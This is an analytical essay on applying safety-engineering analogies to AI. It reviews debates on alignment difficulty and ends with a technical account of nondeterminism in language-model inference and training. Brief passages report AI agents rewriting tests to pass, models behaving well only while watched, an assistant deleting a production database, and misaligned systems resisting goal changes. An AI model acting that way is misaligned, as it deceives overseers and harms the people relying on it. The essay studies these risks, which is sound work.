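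A model used in American health care illustrates their point. It selected patients for extra care by predicting what each would cost, because its developers assumed that sicker patients cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers were concerned about bias but did not see that they had introduced it by choosing to predict cost. As with the lander, the component worked as designed, and even perfect cost predictions would have done the same harm.

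Boeing made a related mistake with the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company told regulators that a new subsystem was already proven on a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways and nobody had told the pilots about it. Two of the airliners crashed. Boeing's analogy failed even though the two aircraft had far more in common than a bridge and a language model, so close physical similarity is not enough to make a safety argument sound.

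Kroll and colleagues trace disasters to causes such as constant haste, employees who keep bad news from their managers, and designers who leave the hard decisions to operators and then blame them. Each cause lies in how people behave. A manager who is afraid of missing a deadline skips a check, whether it is on a weld or a training set. In Bartha's terms, the link between the haste and the accident does not depend on what the component is made of, so it holds despite the differences between a neural network and a steel beam.

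Many remedies also don't require knowledge of a model's internals. When an AI assistant deleted a company's production database, the hazard was that an error-prone system had permission to destroy data the company needed. An engineer can remove this hazard by withdrawing the permission, or control it by keeping backups, without knowing anything about the assistant's parameters. The same steps would protect the company from a tired employee's mistakes.

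Kroll and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their argument. They draw mainly on disasters, and investigators of disasters nearly always find haste and ignored warnings, as they did after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Such a collection leaves out organisations that were just as hasty but had no accident, so it cannot show how much haste raises the risk. They also oversimplify one of their main cases, writing that investigators of the Chernobyl disaster found no failed component and no departure from procedure. An international review in 1992 put most of the blame on the reactor's design and on the safety culture, but it also found that the operators had kept less control-rod capacity in reserve than the rules allowed.

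Site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running, supports the case more directly. Managers agree beforehand on an "error budget", the amount of downtime they will accept over a period. If outages use up the budget, the engineers can hold back new features, and a manager who overrules them has to account for the decision. This shows that organisations can manage the failures of vast, constantly changing software. But Kroll and colleagues admit that the discipline accepts a certain amount of failure, whereas safety engineers try to prevent every loss they have defined. They add that it works only if executives have committed to reliability in advance. Outages are also easy to count, while a hospital may use a model for years before anyone notices that it underestimates some patients' needs.

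Even under the system view, engineers who design controls around a model need to know roughly what it can do. That is easy for a model whose only output is a risk score, and much harder for an agent that can write and run its own programs. Kroll and colleagues themselves warn that designers often assume a system can do less than it really can. They show that people can assess a good deal about an AI system without understanding the model inside it, but they do not show that the part requiring such understanding is small.

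### What the National Academies found

The National Academies say their most important finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. They found "minimal interaction" between the two communities. They say that machine learning researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks, and that developers have already put systems into public use without ensuring that the systems were safe. Safety engineers are sceptical of AI models. Some of their standards forbid certain uses of machine learning, and standards bodies have only begun to work out rules for it.

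Safety engineers and machine learning researchers differ partly in where they begin. Safety engineers traditionally follow the "V-model", named for the shape of its diagram. They go down one side from the requirements for the whole system to the design of its parts, and build the parts at the bottom. Then they go up the other side, testing each level against what they wrote on the way down. They also state where the system is meant to operate. A learned component has training examples instead of a written specification to test against, and these are always incomplete because nobody can collect, for example, every possible image. Machine learning researchers also prefer models that work in many settings, so often nobody has written down where a model should not be used.

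The committee compares error rates in machine learning and safety engineering. A 5 percent error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while safety standards let engineers require failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough because the 5 percent includes all labelling mistakes, many of which would be harmless, whereas the engineering figure usually refers to dangerous failures per hour of operation. But the two figures differ by a factor of 50 million, and allowing for the different units would hardly close the gap. The committee thinks closing it by statistical learning alone is "essentially impossible".

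The paper proposes to keep safety engineering's V-model for machine-learning components but change each stage. For a self-driving car, engineers would list the situations the car must handle, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. They would set an accuracy target for each situation and collect enough examples to reach it, so that training could not sacrifice accuracy in rare situations to improve it in common ones. A separate team would gather its own test data. Since the car's vision would still make mistakes, the rest of the design would have to allow for them. For example, if the car could not identify an object 100 metres ahead, it would slow down and look again.

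The plan requires a detector for things the car has never seen, but the committee acknowledges that engineers can test it only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of. Before the car is in use, nobody can check whether these objects represent the ones it will meet. So although engineers can use much of the old process, they cannot promise the old level of assurance. The committee finds that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards.

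### Borrowed words

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean adopting the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its requirements. Their main concern is military use, where an official may approve a system because its documents contain the expected terms.

Khlaaf and Myers West's chief example is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer has to show that the system meets a limit on risk, which someone else must set. Here they draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists calculate the risks and society decides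 which to accept.

A safety framework from Google DeepMind refers to a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this is backwards, because a safety case should show that a system meets a target, not set the target. They also criticise proposals in which developers would argue that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". These proposals do not define a catastrophe or state what probability of one is acceptable, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against such a claim.

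The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In computer security, a red team stages an attack on an organisation to test whether its staff can detect and respond to it. In AI, it has come to mean trying to make a model produce harmful outputs, which its developers then train it to avoid. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the nearest equivalent in safety engineering is stress testing, and that AI red-teaming cannot establish safety because it ignores where and how people will use the model.

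This last complaint does not apply to every version of red-teaming. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes it as a test in which the attackers' goals, knowledge and abilities closely match those of ill-intentioned users in the setting where the model will operate. Following that description would supply much of the missing context. A safety case can also keep its meaning when applied to machine learning. The National Academies cite UL 4600, which covers autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles and requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim.

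The missing limits on risk are a harder problem, and developers did not create it alone. Khlaaf and Myers West say that governments have not settled how much risk from AI the public should bear. They credit some recent work with trying to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but complain that it still states no limits and leaves the decision to "AI advisors". A developer could fairly reply that it cannot show that it meets a limit nobody has set. It could still say which use it has in mind, what probability of harm it assumes is acceptable, and who chose that number. If a developer's "safety case" omits this information, the criticism is justified. Because the criticism is that developers have applied too little safety engineering, it supports the view that safety engineering belongs in AI.

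### Whether safety engineering defines the field

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to a more specific claim, the "Engineering Conception" of AI safety, which holds that research belongs to the field only to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI. They prefer to count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

They judge a definition by whether it explains what the field's central projects have in common and whether adopting it would help reduce harm. They think the Engineering Conception fails both tests. It excludes philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power whatever their goals, studies of what it would mean for an AI system to share human values, and proposals to require a licence for training models above a certain size. None of these uses an engineer's methods, but all aim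 to prevent harm, and some have been central to AI safety from the start. If funders and governments adopted the definition, they would pass over such work and the people who do it, however useful the work was. A company could also call itself committed to safety while ignoring any problem for which engineers have no method.

This is a good argument against making safety engineering an entrance requirement, but it's less clear that anyone defends one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the idea suggested in a 2023 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, but in the passage they quote, Weidinger and colleagues describe their approach only as "inspired by" system safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expressly set aside the weaker claim that developers should apply lessons from safety engineering to AI. So their objection doesn't apply to Varshney's mapping, which offers methods without ruling any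 out, or to Leveson's claim about accidents.

Most of the policy work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear losing would survive under system safety, which includes regulation and the conduct of companies. Their objection does apply to Kroll and colleagues on one point. Kroll and colleagues refuse to ask whether AI itself could be a catastrophe, or what dangers might come from systems that nobody has built yet, because they think such questions distract people from the systems in use now. Their evidence about haste, incentives and interacting parts does not support excluding these questions. Asking how a reactor could fail before anyone builds it is ordinary safety engineering, and researchers can ask the same about an AI system that does not exist yet.

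## The case that machine learning is unlike engineering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth if developers built it with anything like today's methods. Superintelligence is their term for a machine, not yet built, that would surpass people at almost every mental task. One of their reasons is that nobody designs a neural network part by part, so nobody can check one as an engineer checks a design. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, starts from the same fact but thinks that if networks are so unlike rockets, the history of rocketry gives no reason to expect disaster. He put the chance of disaster at about 5 percent.

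### Grown, not built

Yudkowsky and Soares say AIs are grown, not crafted. A developer picks the data and runs the training, much as a farmer picks the seed and waters the field. They contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant. They think research into the insides of neural networks has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they admit they did not calculate the figure.

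IBM's team knew Deep Blue's parts but could not always predict what the program would do. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, later said that a puzzling rook move in the first game came from a bug that made the program choose at random. Still, the team could trace the move to a fault in code they had written.

Developers of a neural network have to work differently when something goes wrong. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself MechaHitler. In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is bad in one way if Grok's builders intended it, and in another if they were pushing Grok in some other direction and could not predict the effect. xAI's account fits the second explanation. The company blamed a few lines of instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people, and said it had found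 them by experiment. So developers can debug a neural network, but in this case they did it by experimenting after the failure.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as AFP reported in *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025). Selective breeding is a precedent, though, since people bred wheat and dogs for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was. But no breeder ever supplied millions of people with a new kind of animal within months of producing it, as AI companies do with new models.

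### The rocket comparison

Yudkowsky's best-known comparison is "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a 2018 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Alignment is the problem of getting a very capable AI to pursue what its makers intend. In the dialogue, people have aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. Alfonso thinks the danger of a "spaceplane" is that high winds will wreck it or bad people will get hold of it. Beth worries that nobody knows how to aim one, so anyone who points a rocket's nose at the Moon and launches it will miss, whatever their intentions.

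Beth's institute is working on a cannonball. It wants to know how fast to fire one, on a perfectly round planet without air, so that it circles the planet forever. With Newton's mechanics this takes one line. Gravity has to supply exactly the acceleration that keeps the ball on its circle, so v²/R = g and

v = √(gR)

which for the Earth is about 7.9 kilometres per second. Beth knows that rockets will not come out of cannons. Her point is that anyone able to steer a rocket to the Moon would find the cannonball easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She doesn't expect mathematics to make a landing certain, only to raise the chance of success from about zero.

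Her argument works for spaceflight because rockets and cannonballs obey the same laws, and the reader knows that Newton found them. Nobody knows whether a comparably simple theory of an AI's goals exists. In Hesse's terms, the existence of such a theory belongs to the neutral analogy, but the dialogue treats it as part of the positive analogy without saying so. Alfonso also suggests letting the pilot adjust the course on the way. The dialogue makes this look foolish, but developers got language models to follow instructions in roughly this way. They had people rate a model's answers, adjusted the parameters and checked the answers again, without first solving a theoretical problem like the dialogue's cannonball problem. Yudkowsky can reply that getting a chatbot to behave well is still far from aligning the much more capable AI that the Moon trip represents.

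### Changes that would destroy a rocket

Pope thinks machine learning is its own kind of thing, like quantum mechanics, where reasoning from bouncing balls leads people astray. His evidence is that networks tolerate changes that would destroy a rocket. Doubling the training data or the size of the model usually improves the model, but doubling a rocket's fuel tanks at random makes it explode. Researchers can also remove or reorder some of a network's layers and often lose only some accuracy. The same is often true when they join half of one network to half of another and train the join a little, whereas a rocket welded together from halves of two different rockets wouldn't fly.

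Much of this tolerance comes from a common design. In most large networks, a layer does not replace the numbers it receives but adds a correction to them:

x_{k+1} = x_k + F_k(x_k)

Here x_k is the list of numbers entering layer k, and F_k is what that layer computes from them. Unlike removing a rocket's fuel tank, removing one layer takes one term out of a long sum, so the later layers still receive roughly their usual input.

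The example of doubling is less fair, because developers who double a model's size normally train the larger model from scratch. This is comparable to designing a new rocket to carry twice the fuel, and that rocket wouldn't normally explode either.

Readers of Pope's essay replied that he had missed the point of the rocket comparison in Yudkowsky's dialogue, which concerned alignment and not capability. They read the dialogue correctly. A rocket will miss the Moon if the thrust in one manoeuvre is doubled, unless its guidance system corrects the error. Pope's examples show that a network's competence is hard to ruin, but they don't show what its goals will be, and Yudkowsky fears that a competent network could easily end up with the wrong ones.

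This reply does not address another of Pope's arguments. He observes that alignment methods, such as training on people's ratings, have kept working as models became more capable, and he expects the remaining difficulties to be "ordinary engineering challenges". That phrase is odd given his view that machine learning is unlike engineering. Unlike the doubled model, this record is evidence about aim. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that a researcher at Anthropic first wrote for colleagues, gives the argument some support by calling most current language models "pretty well aligned". As the title shows, the researcher does not think this settles the matter for later models.

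Yudkowsky and Pope also disagree about what a mistake would mean. In the podcast interview that Pope was answering, Yudkowsky said that people building their first rocket are bound to be wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if their error made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel. Pope replied that Yudkowsky is an onlooker predicting that the rocket will fail, not its builder, so a mistake on his part would make success more likely. Both are right about the person they describe, because errors in a plan usually hurt it, while errors in a criticism of the plan usually favor it.

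Pope also quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky mocks people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because brains are networks too. Yudkowsky was right to criticize this inference, but neural networks became very capable anyway. An argument from a bad analogy can still have a true conclusion, so even if Pope has shown that the rocket analogy is bad, he has not shown that alignment is easy.

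### Whether anyone is attacking

Yudkowsky also argues from computer security. In his essays on the "security mindset", a term he took from the security expert Bruce Schneier, he contrasts it with ordinary caution. An ordinarily cautious person thinks of possible attacks and blocks each one, for example by tightly restricting access to the file of users' passwords. Someone with the security mindset tries to make the system depend on fewer assumptions, for example by storing only scrambled passwords, so that a thief who steals the file gains little. He uses the comparison to argue that a plan for alignment is worth little if it works only until something clever looks for its weak point.

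An adversary changes what a success rate means. Suppose a defence stops 99 percent of attacks. If attackers make n independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a defence stops 99 percent of attacks, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95 percent, and the attackers will then repeat whatever worked. Pope agrees that such a defence soon stops almost nothing, but he says that training has no adversary. The algorithm that adjusts the parameters does not search for ways around the developers' wishes, and it won't change to defeat a method that worked last time. He would therefore call a method that produces a well-behaved AI 99 percent of the time very close to a full solution.

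Pope's critics answered that a neutral training process may produce an AI that isn't neutral. Pope had already granted that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but he adds that it could not sabotage research done before it existed, so developers should concentrate on never creating one. The critics think this is why developers need the security mindset beforehand, when they choose what to train for. The two sides agree about most of the facts but disagree about how many ways of training would produce a hostile system. They can't settle that from experience with computer security, which is useful for deciding how to behave if developers have an adversary or can't rule one out.

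Whether Pope's 99 percent is good enough also depends on how bad the other 1 percent is. If developers train 300 systems and each has an independent 1 percent chance of turning out badly, the same formula gives a 95 percent chance of at least one bad system, even without an attacker. That record would be fine if the bad system were a rude chatbot, but nowhere near a solution if a single bad system could kill everyone.

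Pope jokes that nobody would raise children by a book called "The Security Mindset and Parenting". Parents do lock up bleach, though, and they don't need to suspect a toddler of bad intentions to do so.

### Arguing from disasters

In *Resources for Chapter 10*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the alignment of superintelligence "a cursed problem". The chapter compares it with other engineering problems that defeated capable people, including space probes and nuclear reactors. Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains that engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars until a spacecraft enters its atmosphere. The book describes a similar gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after", when it could do both. Developers can test their ideas only before the AI reaches that point, but need them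 to work on the first attempt afterward.

The reactor comparison is about control. Each fission in a reactor causes k further fissions on average, so the reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In uranium-235, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons arrive late, some many seconds after the fission. While k stays below roughly 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these late neutrons, so operators have time to respond. Above that value, the power can multiply within a fraction of a second. Adler notes that nuclear scientists know this threshold, but nobody knows the equivalent one for an AI system.

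Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is unlike anything engineers build, yet they argue from engineers' failures. They can defend this apparent inconsistency by replying that the difference makes their argument stronger. Engineers who could calculate the forces on every part still lost spacecraft because they could not test them in the conditions that mattered, so developers who understand much less about their systems should expect to do worse. This reply passes Bartha's test. In the engineering cases, errors stayed hidden because engineers could not test for them in those conditions, and knowing less about how a system works does not weaken that connection. The difference would defeat an argument from engineering's successes, but this argument relies only on its failures.

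The successes fit this reading too. NASA's Viking 1 landed safely on Mars in 1976, on the agency's first attempt, and in 1942 the first nuclear reactor ran much as Enrico Fermi had calculated. Both teams succeeded the first time largely because they had the kind of theory that AI developers lack.

But the reply works only if no other difference between the fields supports the opposite conclusion, and some do. A developer can copy a model, run it millions of times and retrain it cheaply, none of which NASA could do with a lander. Pope also expects AI capabilities to grow smoothly. If he is right, developers will encounter systems that can do limited harm, and can learn from them, before they encounter one that can do unlimited harm. Adler considers a version of this hope, in which developers catch a misaligned system early and switch it off, but objects that the plan for catching it would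 then have to work the first time. He is "a little torn" about this, because he feels that extra safeguards ought to help somehow. He also says that spacecraft differ from superintelligence on the point most important to the book's argument, because NASA can pay for another attempt.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, make a different complaint, that the theory can't be proved wrong. If good behaviour before the gap tells us nothing about behaviour after it, well-behaved models can never count against the theory. The complaint is fair for evidence from behaviour, but the comparison with Deep Blue suggests another kind of evidence that could count. If researchers could say what the numbers in a model meant, and correctly predict from them what the model would do in untried situations, Yudkowsky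 and Soares would lose one of their main premises.

People who disagree about how hard alignment is even use engineering projects as their scale. *How hard a problem is alignment?* discusses a well-known diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which ranks possible difficulties from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo programme, to impossible. Apollo cost about 200 billion dollars in today's money. The essay argues that if alignment is that hard, the world should spend far more on it and can easily afford to, and that if it is close to impossible, governments should pause AI development.

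### Several sources at once

In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt described two approaches to the risks of machine learning. The one he calls "Engineering" extrapolates from present-day systems, and has little to do with engineering in the usual sense. "Philosophy" starts from thought experiments about much more capable systems. Steinhardt began mostly on the Engineering side, and says that the typical machine learning researcher has almost no sympathy for Philosophy. He came to think that people need both, and added human beings as another source of predictions. He proposed that people stop looking for one right source, which he calls an anchor, and instead make a prediction from each and weigh the results.

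The anchors fail in different ways. Present-day systems are real and open to experiment, but they can mislead when increasing a quantity changes how something behaves. For example, a little uranium does nothing dramatic, but enough of it packed closely together starts a chain reaction. People are an existing example of high intelligence, but a model's abilities can be very unlike theirs. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, passed difficult exams but, as Pope notes, could not reliably count the words in a sentence. Thought experiments can cover systems that nobody has built, but they are a poor guide to how likely anything is or when it will happen.

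In 2022, AI systems gave little evidence about whether an agent told to make a program pass its tests would rewrite the tests instead, since they could hardly do the job at all. People sometimes cheat in this way, and in a thought experiment, a perfect optimiser would cheat whenever cheating was easier and the instructions did not exclude it. Developers have since caught agents rewriting tests. Another thought experiment suggested that a capable model might behave well only while it was being trained or tested, and researchers now look for this in real models.

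Pope argues that brains and language models learn in similar ways, mostly by predicting what comes next and partly from reward, so developers can learn from how people come to have values. This is a better analogy than one based only on both having neurons, because it depends on a shared cause, the way both learn. But it is only partly reassuring. Most children learn not to steal, but some learn to avoid getting caught, which is one reason societies have police. Policing also relies on no thief being stronger than everyone else combined.

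Steinhardt's method leaves the weights to judgement, so a person who wants a particular answer can choose weights that give it. The method is still useful because it makes that choice visible. The weights should also change with the question, as Bartha's test would require. For example, the comparison with humans should get a lot of weight when the question is whether a learner can pick up deception, but little when it is how fast a machine can copy itself.

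### Biology and medicine

If AI systems are grown, biology may be a better source of concepts than engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares call interpretability researchers "the biochemists of AI". They add that biologists understand their subject much better than AI researchers understand theirs, even though AI researchers can read every number in a model and biologists can't read the position of every atom.

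Their own favourite analogy from biology is evolution, which they use to argue that training for one goal can produce a system that pursues a different one. Natural selection favoured people who sought out sugar and fat, and their descendants like ice cream, which no early human tasted. Adler points out that even someone who predicted the taste for sugar and fat would hardly have guessed that people would want them frozen.

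Pope objects that selection acts on genes, which set up the brain's learning and its rewards, while a person acquires particular wants during one lifetime. A modern child comes to like ice cream by eating it. Early and modern humans are therefore two learners trained on different experiences, whereas developers worry about one trained system meeting something new. This is a strong objection to using the ice cream example to predict how AIs will behave. Pope's conclusion that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions is less convincing, because a more capable system may discover actions that never came up in training and so were never rewarded or punished.

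Animal breeders expect that changing one trait will change others that seem unrelated, whereas an engineer who strengthens an aircraft's wing does not expect the radio to change. Starting in 1959, Dmitri Belyaev bred foxes in Siberia for tameness alone, and after some generations a number of them had floppy ears and white patches. (Critics have since found that some farmed foxes already had such traits.) Something similar happened in machine learning when xAI made Grok more likely to give offence and it began calling itself MechaHitler.

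Biology also makes Pope's examples less surprising. Plants often survive a doubling of their chromosomes, and bread wheat has six sets, compared with two in most animals. So a system can tolerate doubling without being as strange as quantum mechanics.

Biology supports Pope's critics on adversaries, because selection can produce resistance without hostile intent. An antibiotic may kill 99 percent of the bacteria in an infection and leave the few that resist it, which then multiply. Similarly, if developers train a model until a detector stops finding bad behaviour, they may remove the behaviour, or they may select for forms of it that the detector misses. Inspecting an aircraft wing is different, because the cracks don't change in response.

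Russell's comparison with medicines was useful because doctors can test drugs that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Machine learning differs in that the product itself is poorly understood. With aspirin, chemists knew the molecule but not how it acted on the body, which nobody had designed.

Another lesson from medicine is that a good result in one species may not hold in another. In London in 2006, six volunteers received a new antibody at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in animals, and all six suffered organ failure. They had received it within minutes of one another, so the doctors could not see how the first man reacted in time to spare the rest. Researchers now usually wait longer after dosing the first volunteer. AI developers can similarly release a new model to a few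 users first, but they have more trouble accumulating evidence the way medicine does. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1899 and human bodies have hardly changed, so old trials still count. A company that replaces its model every few months has to find out how much of the evidence about the old model applies to the new one.

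## Determinism and predictability

A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, whereas a flight computer must respond to the same readings in the same way. Some people conclude that machine learning is random in a way that engineering is not. The National Academies make a similar distinction, saying that redundancy, formal verification and human oversight help in "deterministic systems" but that machine learning components will need new defences.

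This complaint combines four separate issues. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. The program that runs a language model usually picks each word partly by chance. The hardware may round the same calculation differently from one run to the next. And a model can surprise people even when chance plays no part, because nobody can say what such a large fixed function will do with a new input. Developers can remove the chance from word choice with one setting, and the variation from rounding with a good deal of work, but neither change makes a model easy to predict.

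### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token it knows (a token is a word or part of a word). The program running the model turns the scores zᵢ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The program draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The lower the temperature T, the more often it picks the top-scoring token, and at temperature zero it always does. The same question should therefore always get the same answer at temperature zero, but in practice it often doesn't.

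The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it keeps only a fixed number of digits, about 16 in the common double-precision format. In that format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because adding 0.1 to so large a number changes none of the digits the computer keeps, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a program added four numbers and their negatives in random orders and produced 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero.

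A graphics processor that multiplies the same two tables of numbers a thousand times gets exactly the same result every time. Large models run on these processors, which do many calculations at once on separate cores, and many people thought the models' output varied because the cores finished in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation, because running a language model normally involves no step that depends on which core finishes first.

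The variation comes from other people's requests, which the server processes in the same batch. The size of the batch depends on the load on the server, and it can affect the order in which numbers are added. A large batch contains enough sums for each core to do whole ones, but with a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the program may split a long sum among several cores and then combine their results. Four numbers that one core would add as ((a + b) + c) + d are then added as (a + b) + (c + d), and the different rounding may change the last digits. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice.

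To see how often this happens, the lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new routines increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

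Whether the original server was deterministic depends on what counts as its input. If it had received exactly the same set of requests, it would have given the same answers. But each user saw only one of those requests, so the server looked random to them.

Later work found that the repair was slow and less complete than it first seemed. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling eleven requests lost 56 percent of its speed when only one of them needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast routines and pads the batches to a constant shape, since most of those routines give a token the same result at any position in a batch of a given shape. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the repair works only while the hardware and software stay the same, and companies often run one model on several kinds of chip. It also describes how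 other people's requests can affect a result more directly. Some models send each token to only a few of their subnetworks, and when these have limited capacity, the choice of subnetworks can depend on what else is in the batch.

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable modes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) say in *Vosti* that nobody had defined what such a mode should guarantee. They propose that, for a fixed model and set-up, any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random number generator must get identical tokens and bit-identical logits at every position both answers reach. They tested this by varying the batches, splitting prompts into pieces of different sizes, reusing stored results from earlier requests, and comparing scores from writing an answer token by token with scores from reading the finished answer in one pass.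 Of four repeatable configurations, three passed every test on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons in every test on another, Gemma 3 4B.

Qin and colleagues built a serving program that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and proved that it meets their definition if the compiler and a few other parts work correctly. It is slower than the other two programs in their ordinary modes. They also warn that their definition does not require correct answers, so a server could satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer every time.

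Numerical variation is a poor argument that machine learning is unlike engineering, because people have measured the fault, traced it to a component, fixed it with a known loss of speed, and found the cases the fix missed. Chatbot outputs are still not repeatable, largely because companies prefer speed.

### Training the same model twice

Training starts from random parameters and usually takes the examples in random order. A computer produces both from a "seed", a number that determines the sequence of random choices, so developers who fix the seed and the arithmetic can repeat a training run exactly. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used this to test how much a tiny change matters when nothing else varies. They trained a network for a while, copied it, altered the copy slightly and trained both on the same examples in the same order. Early in training, changing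 a single parameter reliably led the two networks to different solutions, but the same change later did not. The researchers counted the solutions as different if the loss rose along the straight line between the two final sets of parameters.

Training can be deterministic and still hard to predict, somewhat like the weather. The comparison is loose because the gap between the networks did not grow exponentially, as it would in textbook chaos. Wider or shallower networks and a gentler start to training reduced the effect but did not remove it.

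D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that it can matter which valley a network ends up in, even if both are equally low. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on the test set, much as two equations in three unknowns have many solutions. These models may behave very differently elsewhere, and the test set gives no reason to choose one over another.

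Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test set, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score was little help in predicting its performance. The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting values. Two of these models gave equally reliable probabilities for the four types of camera seen in training, but their reliability clearly differed on a fifth type. A hospital that bought a new camera would, like the doctors in Jordan's ultrasound story, have been using a tool whose track record came from other equipment.

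D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault that every copy of a model would share. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. A model that makes the best possible use of such training pictures has to use the ink, so retraining it with another seed would not help. In an underspecified process, a better model with the same test accuracy may be available, but the developers have not specified the requirements that would select it.

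More recent studies use language models, and their findings differ somewhat on how much the seed matters. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small models and found them highly consistent, apart from some outliers. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined single skills in models of the same family, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and others learned it suddenly, at widely different times. At the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten succeeded. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many skills can rise smoothly even when each skill appears at a different time. Baherwani and colleagues mostly tested each skill on one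 example, but they report the same pattern with larger sets.

Training seems to give more predictable results in larger models. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last layers of a language model with random values and retrained it, 80 times, on text that included some multiple-choice exam questions. With half a billion parameters, some of the models scored at least as well as guessing, while others scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required form. With 1.5 billion, all of them scored around the guessing level or above. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. They also found less agreement on rare words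 than on common ones, as D'Amour's results would suggest. All these models are far smaller than the ones companies sell, and training one of those fifty times to see whether the pattern holds would cost too much.

Manufacturers also get varying results from one process, so they check each product against a tolerance. Developers need to test only one copy of a released model, because every copy has exactly the same parameters, whereas a steel mill can't sell a beam it has tested to destruction. If developers retrain the model, even with only a different random seed, the parameters change and they need to test it again.

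### Repeatable and still unpredictable

SHA-256, a function that programmers use to check whether a file has changed, turns any file into 256 bits. It is deterministic, but the only known way to find its output for a new file is to run it, and changing one letter of the file changes about half the bits of the output. A casino owner can't predict where the next roulette ball will land but can forecast the year's takings quite well. Structural engineers are more like the casino owner. They routinely build with timber that varies from plank to plank, for winds that nobody can foresee, because they know how much both vary.

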